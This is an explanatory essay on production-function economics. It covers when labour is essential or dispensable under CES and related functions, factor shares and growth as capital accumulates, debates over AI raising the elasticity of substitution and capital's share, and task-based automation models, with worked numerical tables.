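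The reverse implication does hold under constant returns. If a fixed amount of labour limits output, labour must be essential, because if some number of machines could make one unit without labour, a million times as many could make a million units, and output would have no limit.

Shephard (1969), in *Proof of the Law of Diminishing Returns*, made the same distinction for any number of inputs. He called an input "strongly limitational" if every fixed amount of it limits output, and gave an example of an essential input that is not. He also argued that Cobb-Douglas is, strictly speaking, not a production function, because efficient production of a given output never takes unlimited amounts of any input. He thought this an obvious physical fact. On the Cobb-Douglas isoquant KL = 1, however, a firm can make one unit with a million machines and a millionth of a worker, and removing even one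 machine would reduce output.

If he is right, then under constant returns any essential input also limits output. Suppose that labour is essential and that no efficient method of making one unit of output uses more than, say, a thousand machines. Each unit then requires some minimum amount of labour, so total output cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the labour available. Shephard made the same complaint about CES functions, but it is correct only for σ of 1 or less. For σ = 2, the isoquant runs from one axis to the other, and no efficient method uses more than four units of either input.

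### The slope at the axis and the choke wage

Firms choose inputs so that the marginal rate of substitution equals w/r, the wage relative to the price of a machine. As labour use falls to zero, this rate approaches the slope of the isoquant at the axis. If that slope is finite, it is the choke wage, the relative wage at which firms stop hiring labour. If it is infinite, firms hire some labour at any wage.

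For a CES function the marginal rate of substitution is proportional to (K/L)^(1/σ). At any finite σ, this rises without limit as L falls to zero, so there is no choke wage. For σ = 2, a firm uses 4/(1+w/r)² workers per unit, which is positive at every finite wage:

| w/r | Workers per unit | Machines per unit | Unit cost | Cost with machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2r | 4r |
| 19 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 3.8r | 4r |
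| 199 | 0.0001 | 3.96 | 3.98r | 4r |

Output is possible without labour in this case, but firms would still hire some at any finite wage, because the marginal product of labour rises without limit as the amount employed approaches zero.

However, the gain from hiring gets very small. When a worker costs 199 times as much as a machine, a firm making 1,000 units minimises its costs by employing a tenth of a worker, which saves half a per cent compared with employing nobody. If employing anyone also means paying for heating, lighting and a payroll department, the firm would do better with no workers. The formula leaves out such fixed costs and assumes that labour can be hired in arbitrarily small amounts.

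With perfect substitutes, the marginal rate of substitution is (1-α)/α everywhere. In the running example it is 1, so firms employ only workers if the wage w is below r, the price of one machine, and only machines if w is above r, which makes r the choke wage.

A choke wage does not require a straight isoquant. Irmen and Maußner (2017), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*, give an example of a function in which labour is essential and capital is not. Swapping the inputs and choosing convenient numbers gives

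Y = K/4 + KL/(K+L)

Machines alone produce K/4, as they do for σ = 2. Workers alone produce nothing, so the function does not imply that steel can be made by hand. As L falls to zero, labour's marginal product approaches 1 and capital's approaches 1/4, so the isoquant's slope at the axis is 4. Firms therefore hire no one once a worker costs more than four machines. With σ = 2, they would still keep some workers at that wage, even though making a unit without labour takes the same number of machines under both functions.

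In the function with the choke wage, σ is approximately K/(2L) near the axis, so it grows without limit as labour disappears. Each one per cent rise in K/L raises the marginal rate of substitution by 1/σ per cent. Since K/L also rises without limit, the marginal rate of substitution can stay finite only if σ keeps growing. Assuming a constant, finite σ therefore rules out a choke wage. Solow noted in 1956 that w/r tends to a finite limit if isoquants reach the axes at a slope between vertical and horizontal.

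The same condition determines whether old machines are retired. Solow describes work by Levhari in which labour can move between machines built at different dates. If the marginal product of the first worker on an old machine is finite, rising wages eventually make the machine unprofitable to staff, and its owner retires it. If the marginal product rises without limit as labour on the machine approaches zero, the owner always employs some labour on it, however little.

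Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, give an example in which robots and people share a task. Writing R for robot services and H for human work, the amount of the task performed is

νR + μH + R^α H^(1-α)

where ν, the robot efficiency, and μ are positive, and α is between 0 and 1. Without any people, robots still perform νR. But the last term, a Cobb-Douglas function, is what they accomplish by working together, and it makes the first bit of human work extremely productive. Human work has a marginal product of μ + (1-α)(R/H)^α, which rises without limit as H falls to zero, while that of robots falls only to ν. With ν = μ = 1, α = 1/2 and ten thousand robots per person, one more person is worth about 51 more robots. Firms employ people in this task at all prices, even though robots could do all of it.

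Ray and Mookherjee use the example to distinguish the technical feasibility of full automation from its economic viability. Under their function, a robot that can perform every job still doesn't eliminate any job entirely. With a straight-line isoquant, the same robot eliminates jobs entirely once it is cheap enough. The isoquant's slope at the axis explains this difference and also determines what happens to wages.

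### A test using the cost function

The unit cost function gives a second test of whether labour is essential. Labour is dispensable exactly when c(r, w) stays finite as w rises without limit.

Half of the proof is immediate. If some number of machines can make a unit of output without labour, a firm never needs to pay more per unit than the rent on those machines, however high the wage.

For the other half, suppose unit cost never exceeds some amount B. At a wage of w, the cheapest method uses at most B/w workers and at most B/r machines, since otherwise one input alone would cost more than B. As w rises, B/w shrinks towards zero while B/r stays the same. So B/r machines can make a unit with as little labour as we like and, in the limit, with none.

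In the running example, the test gives the following results:

| σ | Unit cost c(r, w) | c as w rises without limit | c/w as w rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | ½(√r + √w)² | no limit | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2√(rw) | no limit | 0 |
| 2 | 4rw/(r+w) | 4r | 0 |
| infinite | 2 × the lower of r and w | 2r | 0 |

When cost has a finite limit, the isoquant meets the axis at that limit divided by r, which here is 4 machines and 2 machines.

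The last column gives the least labour needed to produce a unit of output. As w rises relative to r, machines become almost free compared with workers, and c/w approaches the labour a firm needs per unit when it can use as many machines as it wants. This limit is half a worker for σ = 1/2 and zero for Cobb-Douglas, where labour is essential but the amount can be as small as one likes.

The two limits are easy to confuse. In their condition on robots that build robots, Ray and Mookherjee let the price of machines fall to zero while holding the price of tasks fixed, which is equivalent to taking the limit of c/w. That limit is zero both at σ = 1 and above it, so we can't use it to determine whether labour is essential.

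A choke wage also appears in the cost function. By Shephard's lemma, cost rises with the wage as long as firms use any labour. For σ = 2, cost approaches 4r as the wage rises but never reaches it. For Y = K/4 + KL/(K+L), cost reaches 4r when the wage is 4r and stays there at higher wages.

### Points on the axis as limits

The derivation of the CES function from unit costs used only finite, positive prices, at which a firm always uses some of both inputs. Varying w/r over all possible values therefore gives every point on the isoquant between the axes, but not the endpoints. For σ = 2, a firm's choice approaches 4 machines and no workers as the wage rises, but does not reach that combination at any finite wage. Irmen and Maußner accordingly define output without labour as the limit of F(K, L) as L falls to zero.

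Prices and costs do not guarantee that this limit describes a factory with no workers. Suppose the formula for σ = 2 holds for every positive amount of labour, but the machines will not start unless someone presses a button. Pressing it takes a negligible amount of time, so costs at every finite wage are the same as they would be without the button. Labour is still essential, but we could not tell this from any cost data.

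Shephard's assumptions exclude technologies that need some labour but for which any positive amount, however small, is enough. He requires the set of input combinations that can produce a given output to include its own boundary, so if a unit can be made with 4 machines and any positive amount of labour, it can also be made with 4 machines alone. He thought this property mattered only mathematically. For most purposes he is right, since an economy with one worker per billion machines is hardly different from one with none. But under his assumptions, the claim that machines can produce output with no labour at all is partly an assumption about continuity.

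Assuming that σ stays constant all the way to the axis is a larger extrapolation. Ray and Mookherjee note that assuming every input is necessary restricts the elasticity of substitution only near the axes. So σ could be 2 over the whole observed range and still fall below 1 closer to the axis, which would make labour essential.

### The Inada conditions and essential resources

Models of economic growth often assume four limits known as the Inada conditions, after a 1963 paper by Ken-Ichi Inada. With the other input fixed, the marginal product of each input must go to infinity as the quantity of that input goes to zero, and to zero as the quantity goes to infinity.

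Irmen and Maußner proved that, for a production function with two inputs, constant returns and positive but diminishing marginal products, these conditions hold exactly when both inputs are essential and output rises without limit as either input grows without limit.

If labour is essential, machines produce nothing without workers. Under constant returns, a million machines with four workers produce as much per machine as one machine with four millionths of a worker. Output per machine therefore falls to zero as the number of machines grows and the number of workers stays fixed. Capital's marginal product also falls to zero, because it is less than output per machine when labour's marginal product is positive and part of output is therefore attributable to workers.

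Among CES functions, only Cobb-Douglas satisfies all four Inada conditions. When σ = 1/2, labour's marginal product never exceeds 2, however few workers there are, and when σ = 2, capital's marginal product never falls below 1/4, however many machines there are. A CES model that assumes the Inada conditions therefore rules out production without labour, along with every elasticity of substitution except 1. Irmen and Maußner observe that the usual justification for the conditions is analytical convenience, and that Inada offered no economic reason either.

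An unlimited marginal product at zero is neither necessary nor sufficient for an input to be essential, as the running example shows. When σ = 2, the marginal product of labour rises without limit as labour falls to zero, but machines can produce output alone. When σ = 1/2, the marginal product of labour never exceeds 2, but there is no output without labour. Firms keep hiring when σ = 1/2 because the marginal product of machines falls to zero as labour does, so a worker becomes ever more valuable relative to a machine.

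Shephard required that efficient methods use limited amounts of each input. From this he derived a law of diminishing returns, which says that limiting the essential inputs to some positive level also limits output. Fare and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, showed that Shephard's requirement is inconsistent with the Inada conditions.

The distinction between essential and limiting inputs has been most useful in practice in the economics of exhaustible resources. In a 1974 paper, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal called a resource essential if no output is possible without it. Suppose the running example uses oil instead of labour. If σ is 1/2, each barrel yields less than 2 units, so a stock of 100 barrels yields less than 200 units over the whole future, and output must eventually dwindle to nothing.

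If σ is 1, oil is still essential but there is no such ceiling. Baumgärtner (2003), in *The Inada conditions for material resource inputs reconsidered*, recounts Solow's 1974 result that an economy can then keep consumption constant for ever on a finite stock. Dasgupta and Heal found that if a resource's marginal product rises without limit as its use falls to zero, the best plan runs the stock down towards zero but never exhausts it, much as firms in the σ = 2 example never dismiss their last workers.

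Unlike oil, labour is not depleted by use. If labour is essential and σ is below 1, annual output has a ceiling, but it can stay at that level indefinitely.

### Energy, land and materials

A factory without workers still uses electricity, land and materials. If a model includes these inputs, full replacement of labour means that output is positive when labour is zero and all other inputs, not just machines, are positive.

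With more than two inputs, even the Inada conditions no longer make labour essential. Irmen and Maußner give a counterexample with three inputs. If they are machines K, energy E and labour L, one version of it is

Y = √(KE) + K^(1/2) E^(1/4) L^(1/4)

Although all the marginal products satisfy the Inada conditions, 16 machines and 16 units of energy produce 16 units of output without any workers. One worker raises output to 24, and 16 workers raise it to 32. Production requires machines and energy but not labour, though firms hire some workers at every wage.

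Inputs can also be essential as a group without being essential individually. Shephard calls a combination of inputs essential if output is zero when all of them are missing. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, each good requires capital and a set of tasks, and either people or robots can perform each task. Robots alone can perform all the tasks and, in many versions of the model, so can people. Output is therefore zero if there are neither people nor robots, but human labour is not essential by itself.

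Materials are subject to a physical constraint that does not apply to labour. Baumgärtner starts from the conservation of mass, which implies that any material in a product must have gone into making it. If a kilogram of a product contains at least 100 grams of a material, then a kilogram of the material makes at most 10 kilograms of the product, no matter how much capital and labour the firm uses. Both the average and the marginal product of the material are therefore limited, which contradicts the Inada conditions. These limits apply only to materials that end up in the product, not to catalysts or immaterial services.

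Whether labour is essential depends on which production methods exist. Conservation of mass does not require a minimum amount of labour per unit of output, because labour is not physically part of the product.

A nested CES function can represent both facts. Suppose that machines and workers combine with an elasticity of 2 into a bundle V = (½√K + ½√L)², and that the bundle combines with materials M with an elasticity of 1/2:

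Y = 2VM/(V+M)

With 16 machines, no workers and 4 units of materials, V and output are both 4, so labour is dispensable. More machines raise output towards 8, but producing more than 8 units requires more materials. Land or energy could limit output in the same way.

If machines and materials form the bundle instead, and workers combine with it at an elasticity of 1/2, labour is essential and limits output, even if machines and materials are perfect substitutes for each other. An elasticity above 1 somewhere in a production function is therefore not enough to make labour dispensable. Something must be able to replace workers at the point where they enter production.

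## Factor shares and growth as capital accumulates

An economy that keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce approaches production without labour but never reaches it. How workers and machine owners split income as machines accumulate depends on σ, and so does whether adding machines alone can sustain growth.

### Labour's share and the wage

Workers earn wL in total and the owners of machines earn rK. Since w/r = ((1-α)/α)(K/L)^(1/σ), multiplying both sides by L/K gives the ratio of the two incomes:

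wL/(rK) = ((1-α)/α) × (L/K)^((σ-1)/σ)

The cost function leads to the same formula. The input requirements found earlier with Shephard's lemma imply that

wl/(rk) = ((1-α)/α)^σ × (w/r)^(1-σ)

and substituting the expression for w/r turns this into the first formula.

In the running example, one worker with one machine produces 1 unit whatever σ is, and the wage and the rental price are both 1/2. With 100 machines per worker the three functions look very different:

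| σ | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage | Rental price | Income of all 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 0.275 | 27.5 |

The hundred machines together earn about a twenty-fifth of what a single machine earned at the start when σ is 1/2, but almost all income when σ is 2.

Yet the wage for σ = 2 has risen 5.5-fold, because output per worker has risen thirtyfold. If s_K is capital's share, one per cent more machines raises output by s_K per cent and, by the earlier formula F_LK = wr/(σY), raises the wage by s_K/σ per cent. With σ = 2, wages therefore grow half as fast as output, so workers get richer while their share shrinks. In the table the wage rises most for σ = 1, because at σ = 1/2 extra machines soon add almost nothing to output, and at σ = 2 workers receive little of the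 large amount they add.

Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, under competition and constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. When the labour share is above that level, automation lowers it and raises the wage. For example, in a Cobb-Douglas economy with 100 machines per worker, the labour share is 1-α and the wage is (1-α) × 100^α. If automation raises α so that the labour share falls from 50 to 22 per cent, the wage rises from 5 to 8. The wage then falls to 6.3 at a labour share of 10 per cent, and to 4 at 5 per cent.

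For any σ above 1, labour's share tends to zero as machines accumulate, but getting close to zero may take an enormous number of them. With α = 1/2, the share falls to 10 per cent at 81 machines per worker if σ is 2, and at 59,049 if σ is 1.25.

### Technology that augments one factor

Suppose that technology multiplies the productivity of machines by A and that of workers by B, so that AK and BL replace K and L in the CES function. The income ratio becomes

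wL/(rK) = ((1-α)/α) × (BL/(AK))^((σ-1)/σ)

Better machines therefore affect the shares exactly as more machines do. Starting from one machine per worker, doubling A or B changes the labour share from 50 per cent to the following:

| | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines twice as productive | 67% | 50% | 41% |
| Workers twice as productive | 33% | 50% | 59% |

The direction reverses at σ = 1 because the changes in quantity and price have opposite effects on labour's relative income. If every worker can do the work of two, effective labour doubles and its price falls relative to that of machines. When σ is 1/2, the relative price falls to a quarter, so labour's relative income halves. When σ is 2, the relative price falls only by a factor of √2, so labour's relative income rises.

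Under σ = 1/2 the wage itself falls from 0.5 to 0.44, so workers earn less after becoming more productive. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) mentions a related paradox, in which labour-augmenting technology can reduce employment when strong complementarity keeps firms from expanding output. The wage falls because machines have become scarce relative to effective labour. That scarcity gives machines a high return, which encourages investment. Once the number of machines has also doubled, the wage is 1 and the labour share is back at 50 per cent.

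That sequence, repeated continuously, is the standard account of modern growth. For about two centuries, the growth rate of output per head and the labour share were both roughly constant in industrial countries. Trammell and Korinek use a 1961 result by Uzawa to explain that long-run growth of this kind needs technology that augments labour, and enough saving for the stock of machines to keep up. If only A grew while σ was below 1, labour's share would rise towards one. They note that it has instead fallen in recent decades.

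A falling labour share therefore has at least two possible explanations within the CES function. One is that σ is above 1 and machines have become more plentiful or more productive. Another is that σ is below 1 and effective labour has outgrown effective capital. We cannot tell from the share alone which explanation is correct.

### Solow's third example

In 1956 Solow worked out where accumulation leads when technology stands still. The third of his examples is

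Y = (a√K + √L)²

for which σ is 2. Machines on their own produce a²K, so a measures how productive they are without workers. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into machines, and the labour force grows at rate n. Solow measured output after making good the depreciation of capital, so all saving adds to the stock. With k machines per worker, k grows at the rate

sY/K - n = s(a + 1/√k)² - n

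Adding machines lowers output per machine, but never below a². The growth rate of k therefore never falls below sa² - n. If sa² is greater than n, output per head keeps growing indefinitely.

With a = 0.5, n = 0.01 and s = 0.2, sa² is 0.05, five times n. At 100 machines per worker, k grows by 6.2 per cent a year, and at 10,000 by 4.2 per cent. The growth rate keeps falling towards 4 per cent but never reaches it. Output per head eventually grows at almost the same rate as k, while wages grow at about 2 per cent a year. The labour share is 17 per cent at 100 machines per worker and 2 per cent at 10,000.

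Now suppose that people save only 3 per cent. Then sa² is 0.0075, less than n, and growth stops where new machines only just equip the new workers:

k = 1/(√(n/s) - a)²

The economy settles at about 167 machines per worker, with output per head of 55.7 and a wage of 7.5. Labour's share is 1 - a√(s/n), or 13 per cent. The technology is the same as before, and machines could still produce without workers, but the economy saves too little to keep K/L rising.

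In this example, a saving rate of 4 per cent separates growth that eventually stops from growth that continues indefinitely. At 3.9 per cent, output per head still levels off, but at about 6,300, more than a hundred times the level reached with a saving rate of 3 per cent. How far output rises can therefore matter more to people living through the growth than whether it ever stops.

If σ is 1 or below, no saving rate is high enough to keep output per worker growing forever through accumulation alone. If people save 20 per cent of output and population growth n is 0.01, an economy with Y = √(KL) stops growing in per-worker terms at 400 machines and an output of 20 per worker. With σ = 1/2, it stops at 39 machines and an output of 1.95. If σ is above 1, accumulation can sustain growth forever, but whether it does depends on the saving rate, population growth and how much machines produce without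 labour.

Depreciation also makes it harder for growth to continue for ever, if Y is gross output. When a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the condition for endless growth becomes sa² > n + δ. At a depreciation rate of 5 per cent, the economy that saves 20 per cent no longer meets this condition, and it stops growing at about 439 machines per worker, with a labour share of 9 per cent.

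A constant saving rate is also an assumption. Solow considered what happens if people save less as the return on capital falls. He pointed out that saving stops only if some return is so low that people would save nothing, and the technology lets the return fall that far. In his third example, the return never falls below a².

### AI as a change in σ

Trammell and Korinek describe how AI could start this mechanism. Their economy has a constant population and begins with σ below 1. Long-run growth is then the smaller of sA and g_B, where s is the saving rate, A is the productivity of machines and g_B is the growth rate of labour-augmenting technology, because the slower-growing factor limits the other. If AI raises σ permanently above 1, growth becomes the larger of the two. With s = 0.2, A = 0.25 and g_B = 0.02, changing σ alone would raise growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year.

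If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate. Doubling A would raise growth from 5 to 10 per cent, and doubling it again would raise growth to 20 per cent. Growth is finite at any given date but has no upper limit. As long as σ stays finite, wages also accelerate, though less than output. By contrast, AI that makes machines more productive but leaves σ below 1 has modest effects, because labour still limits output.

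Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, supplies the model behind this account. He assumes that all technical progress augments capital, at a constant rate h. For σ below 1, growth per head eventually dies out. For σ = 1, output grows at the constant rate n + αh/(1-α), which is 5 per cent a year if the workforce is constant, h is 10 per cent and α is 1/3. For σ above 1, output in the long run grows at

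h + sY/K

and Y/K itself grows at rate h, so the second term compounds. In a simulation with σ = 1.25, a constant workforce and h = 10 per cent, growth explodes after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are growing by 200 per cent a year, even though capital's share is close to one.

Nordhaus then asked whether the American economy showed signs of approaching such a "Singularity", which he defined as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. He ran six tests:

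| What an approaching Singularity implies | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | close to 1 and hard to tell apart from it | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s; about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | negative |
| Capital's share rising | up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital-output ratio rising ever faster | falling slowly since 1960 | negative |
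| Information capital a growing part of all capital | rising, though the share of computers had recently declined | positive |
| Fast growth hidden by poor measurement | no surge in productivity outside information technology | negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share passes 80 per cent. Extending the share's upward trend of 0.47 percentage points a year put that point at around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implied a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. He published the final version of the paper in 2021, and Trammell and Korinek report the same conclusion on the evidence as of 2020.

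The measured capital share has risen further since. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*, reports that the labour share had fallen to 53.8 per cent in Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which leaves 46.2 per cent for capital. At 0.47 points a year, the capital share would take another 72 years to reach 80 per cent, so Nordhaus's date hardly changes.

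Some of that remainder is not income from capital. According to the Tax Foundation, taxes on production and imports account for 7.0 cents of each dollar and corporate income taxes for another 2.8. Rognlie, cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, attributes much of the rise in capital's share to housing and to firms' markups over cost, both of which have little to do with machines replacing workers.

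Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues report that capital intensity and income shares are rising for software-related assets, which fits Nordhaus's positive result. However, the test on information capital has become harder to run because, as they explain, the national accounts include AI in categories such as software and computing equipment instead of listing it as a separate input.

The extrapolation, which Nordhaus himself called primitive, is a larger problem because it assumes that the process behind the trend will continue. In Trammell and Korinek's account, AI changes σ, and data from an economy with σ below 1 are little help in predicting when that will happen or how fast the economy will change afterwards. The tests are better at showing that an acceleration has not started than at predicting when one will.

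### Piketty and the net elasticity

Well before the current interest in AI, Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) that σ was already above 1. He expected wealth to grow faster than income, and his conclusion about shares depends on the elasticity. Under a CES function the rental price is r = α(Y/K)^(1/σ), so capital's share is

rK/Y = α(K/Y)^((σ-1)/σ)

When the capital-output ratio rises, capital's share rises if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, capital's share falls because the return on capital falls proportionally faster than the ratio rises.

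His evidence, as Trammell and Patel describe it in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share was lower too. If σ were below 1 and nothing else had changed, capital's share should have been higher. Trammell and Patel don't think this is strong evidence. Both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. War damage may also have left so many workers short of equipment that rebuilding hardly lowered returns for a while, and consumers may have shifted between more and less capital-intensive goods.

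Matthew Rognlie's reply of 2014 turns on depreciation. Owners of capital cannot consume the part of the rent that replaces worn-out machines, so an argument about their growing wealth should use net income. The elasticity of substitution for net output differs from the usual gross one. Net output is Y - δK and the net return is r - δ. The wage and F_LK are unchanged, because subtracting δK does not affect what a worker adds. Putting the net quantities into Hamermesh's formula, σ = F_L F_K/(Y F_LK), and using F_LK = wr/(σY), gives

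net σ = σ × (net capital share)/(gross capital share)

Suppose output is 100 and capital earns 35, of which 15 replaces worn-out machines. Capital's gross share is 35 per cent, but its net share is 20/85, or about 24 per cent. A gross elasticity of 1.25 then corresponds to a net elasticity of 0.84. The net elasticity would exceed 1 only if the gross elasticity were above about 1.5. Most estimates are of the gross elasticity, and most are already below 1.

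Rognlie also argued that the capital stock and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions in the two countries, after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods. If so, even Piketty's cases suggest an elasticity below 1.

Trammell and Patel add three pieces of indirect evidence that together make a past σ above 1 hard to defend. First, countries at the technological frontier with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Second, inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots one per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors' focus on saving labour suggests that machines are not yet equivalent to workers. Third, growth at the frontier has been fairly steady, whereas if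 σ had been above 1, every improvement in machines could have raised the growth rate permanently. These findings are only weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

### Capital's share in an automated economy

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital accumulation has limited itself by lowering the return on capital. One per cent more machines lowers the rental price by s_L/σ per cent, where s_L is labour's share, so the total income of machine owners changes by 1 - s_L/σ per cent. If σ is 1/2 and labour's share is 60 per cent, their total income falls by 0.2 per cent, so the owners as a group lose by investing. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of desert oases who keep digging wells until water is nearly worthless.

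Once robots and computers can do enough of the work for σ to exceed 1, adding machines always increases their owners' income, and capital's share approaches one. Income then becomes distributed in the same way as wealth. In the United States the Gini coefficient, which is 0 under complete equality and 1 if one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher, because company shares are more unequally distributed than houses, and because the rich save more and earn better returns. They add that absolute wages may still be very high.

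Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but argues that it need not reach 100 per cent. Unless capital and labour are perfect substitutes, labour's share falls towards zero only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on an additional machine must exceed depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting, however much capital has already accumulated. AI hardware may lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware comes out. If savers require another 3 per cent, the return must exceed 33 per cent a year.

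In the running example with σ = 2, a machine's gross return is ¼(1 + 1/√k), which never falls below 25 per cent. Accumulation therefore continues indefinitely if the hurdle is 8 per cent, but if it is 33 per cent, accumulation stops at about 10 machines per worker, with labour still receiving 24 per cent of income. An elasticity of 2 is thus compatible with an economy that looks quite ordinary.

But I doubt that obsolescence can hold the line for long.

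Obsolescence happens because each year's machines do more for the same money. An improvement of 10 per cent a year raises the hurdle by about 10 points once, but the output from each dollar invested grows every year at a compound rate and eventually exceeds any fixed hurdle. If progress stops, so does obsolescence. Land and energy are a more lasting obstacle. Trammell and Patel put natural resources at about 5 per cent of income today and expect that share to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, in which case machines would not earn most of the income in the end either.

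Albrecht also disputes the remedy that Trammell and Patel propose, a global progressive tax on capital. If savers require a given after-tax return, the tax raises the rental price r that firms pay, and the wage w must fall to keep unit cost at 1. By Shephard's lemma, a one per cent rise in r lowers w by s_K/s_L per cent, which is 0.67 per cent when capital's share is 40 per cent and 4 per cent when it is 80 per cent. Albrecht says workers lose more when σ is high, but for given factor shares a small tax lowers wages by the same percentage whatever σ is, and σ determines only how much the capital stock shrinks. The calculation leaves out what the government does with the revenue.

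In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes the premises. Trammell and Patel assume that people will continue to own the machines and that property rights will hold at any scale. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems can own property, they will end up with the capital. Capital's share of income can be near one whoever owns the capital.

Trammell himself has raised a different problem, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People may want some things, such as concerts, precisely because a human being provides them. He gives an example in which well-being depends on the goods that machines make, K, and on human services, L:

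u = 10(1 - e^(-K)) + (1 - e^(-L))

Labour is dispensable here, and machines offer up to ten times as much well-being as people do. But consumers eventually have enough machine-made goods, so labour's share of spending rises as capital accumulates. With L fixed at 1, the share is 9 per cent when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Labour's share can rise in this way even if machines build more machines without human help and capital grows without limit. The elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of consumption falls as K grows, whereas a CES function assumes that it is constant.

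Nordhaus's data on US consumption give this some support. Across 89 categories since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, although information technology as a group gained share.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Many things besides human services will stay scarce, including natural beaches, minerals and newly invented goods. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent. Some people may also never run out of uses for what machines provide, such as philanthropy or living longer. And because human services take time to enjoy, he argues, people may turn down even a free concert once machines offer better ways to spend an evening.

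## Automating tasks one by one, and what changes with the last task

A two-input CES function treats human work as a single input, but firms automate particular tasks, such as threshing grain and, later, bookkeeping. Joseph Zeira built this idea into a model of growth in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it into the now-standard model of automation in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI and suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

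In a model of this kind, labour is essential as long as people must perform even a small fraction of the tasks. But when that fraction is small, a fixed workforce may be able to produce an enormous amount.

### Elasticities across tasks and within a task

A restaurant has to cook food and wash plates. Cooking more meals does little to make up for a shortage of clean plates, so the elasticity of substitution across the two tasks is low. Within the task of washing up, a plate washed by a machine is as good as one washed by hand, so machines and workers are perfect substitutes. In this section, σ is the elasticity across tasks and is below 1 unless stated otherwise. The elasticity between machines and labour is infinite within any task that machines can perform, and only labour can perform the remaining tasks.

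Suppose that machines can perform a fraction β of all tasks, that every task has the same weight, and that one machine or one worker performs one unit of a task. If machines are cheaper than workers, a unit of an automated task costs r and a unit of any other task costs w. Unit cost is a CES function of these task prices:

c = [βr^(1-σ) + (1-β)w^(1-σ)]^(1/(1-σ))

Shephard's lemma gives k = β(c/r)^σ machines and l = (1-β)(c/w)^σ workers per unit of output. Eliminating the prices, as in the earlier derivation, leads to

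Y = [β^(1/σ) K^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-β)^(1/σ) L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

This is a CES function of capital and labour, but its weights depend on how many tasks firms have automated. Raising β spreads the same machines over more tasks and concentrates the same workers on fewer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, therefore describe automation as "capital depleting" and labour-augmenting. In this formula, automating a task has the same effect as making the workers who do the remaining tasks more productive.

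The formula holds only while machines are cheaper than workers, which requires K/L to be above β/(1-β). Below that ratio, some people still do work that machines could do, a worker and a machine are worth the same, and output is K + L. The isoquant is therefore a straight line below the ratio and a curve with elasticity σ above it.

### How high the ceiling is

As machines accumulate, their term in the formula vanishes and output approaches

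L(1-β)^(-1/(1-σ))

For σ = 1/2, this ceiling is 4L when machines can do half the tasks, 100L at 90 per cent and 10,000L at 99 per cent. With 4 workers, output is:

| Machines | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 400 | 15.8 | 221 | 404 | 404 |
| 40,000 | 16.0 | 397 | 20,201 | 40,004 |
| 4,000,000 | 16.0 | 400 | 39,612 | 4,000,004 |
| Ceiling | 16 | 400 | 40,000 | none |

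Automating the last one per cent of tasks adds nothing to output when there are 100 machines per worker. It doubles output when there are 10,000, and multiplies it by about a hundred when there are a million.

Labour stays essential until the last task is automated, because tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1 cannot fully replace one another. If nobody performs the last one per cent of tasks, output is zero, however well machines perform the rest. In the cost function, c/w approaches (1-β)^(1/(1-σ)) as the wage rises, and this limit is the least labour that a unit of output needs. For σ = 1/2 and β = 0.99, it is a ten-thousandth of a worker. At β = 1, unit cost is r whenever the wage exceeds r, and output no longer requires labour.

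A ceiling of 10,000L is hardly a constraint in practice, because output per worker growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 465 years to increase ten-thousandfold. The claim that people will always have to do something is therefore compatible with almost any growth that anyone alive will see, provided that what they must do is a small enough part of production.

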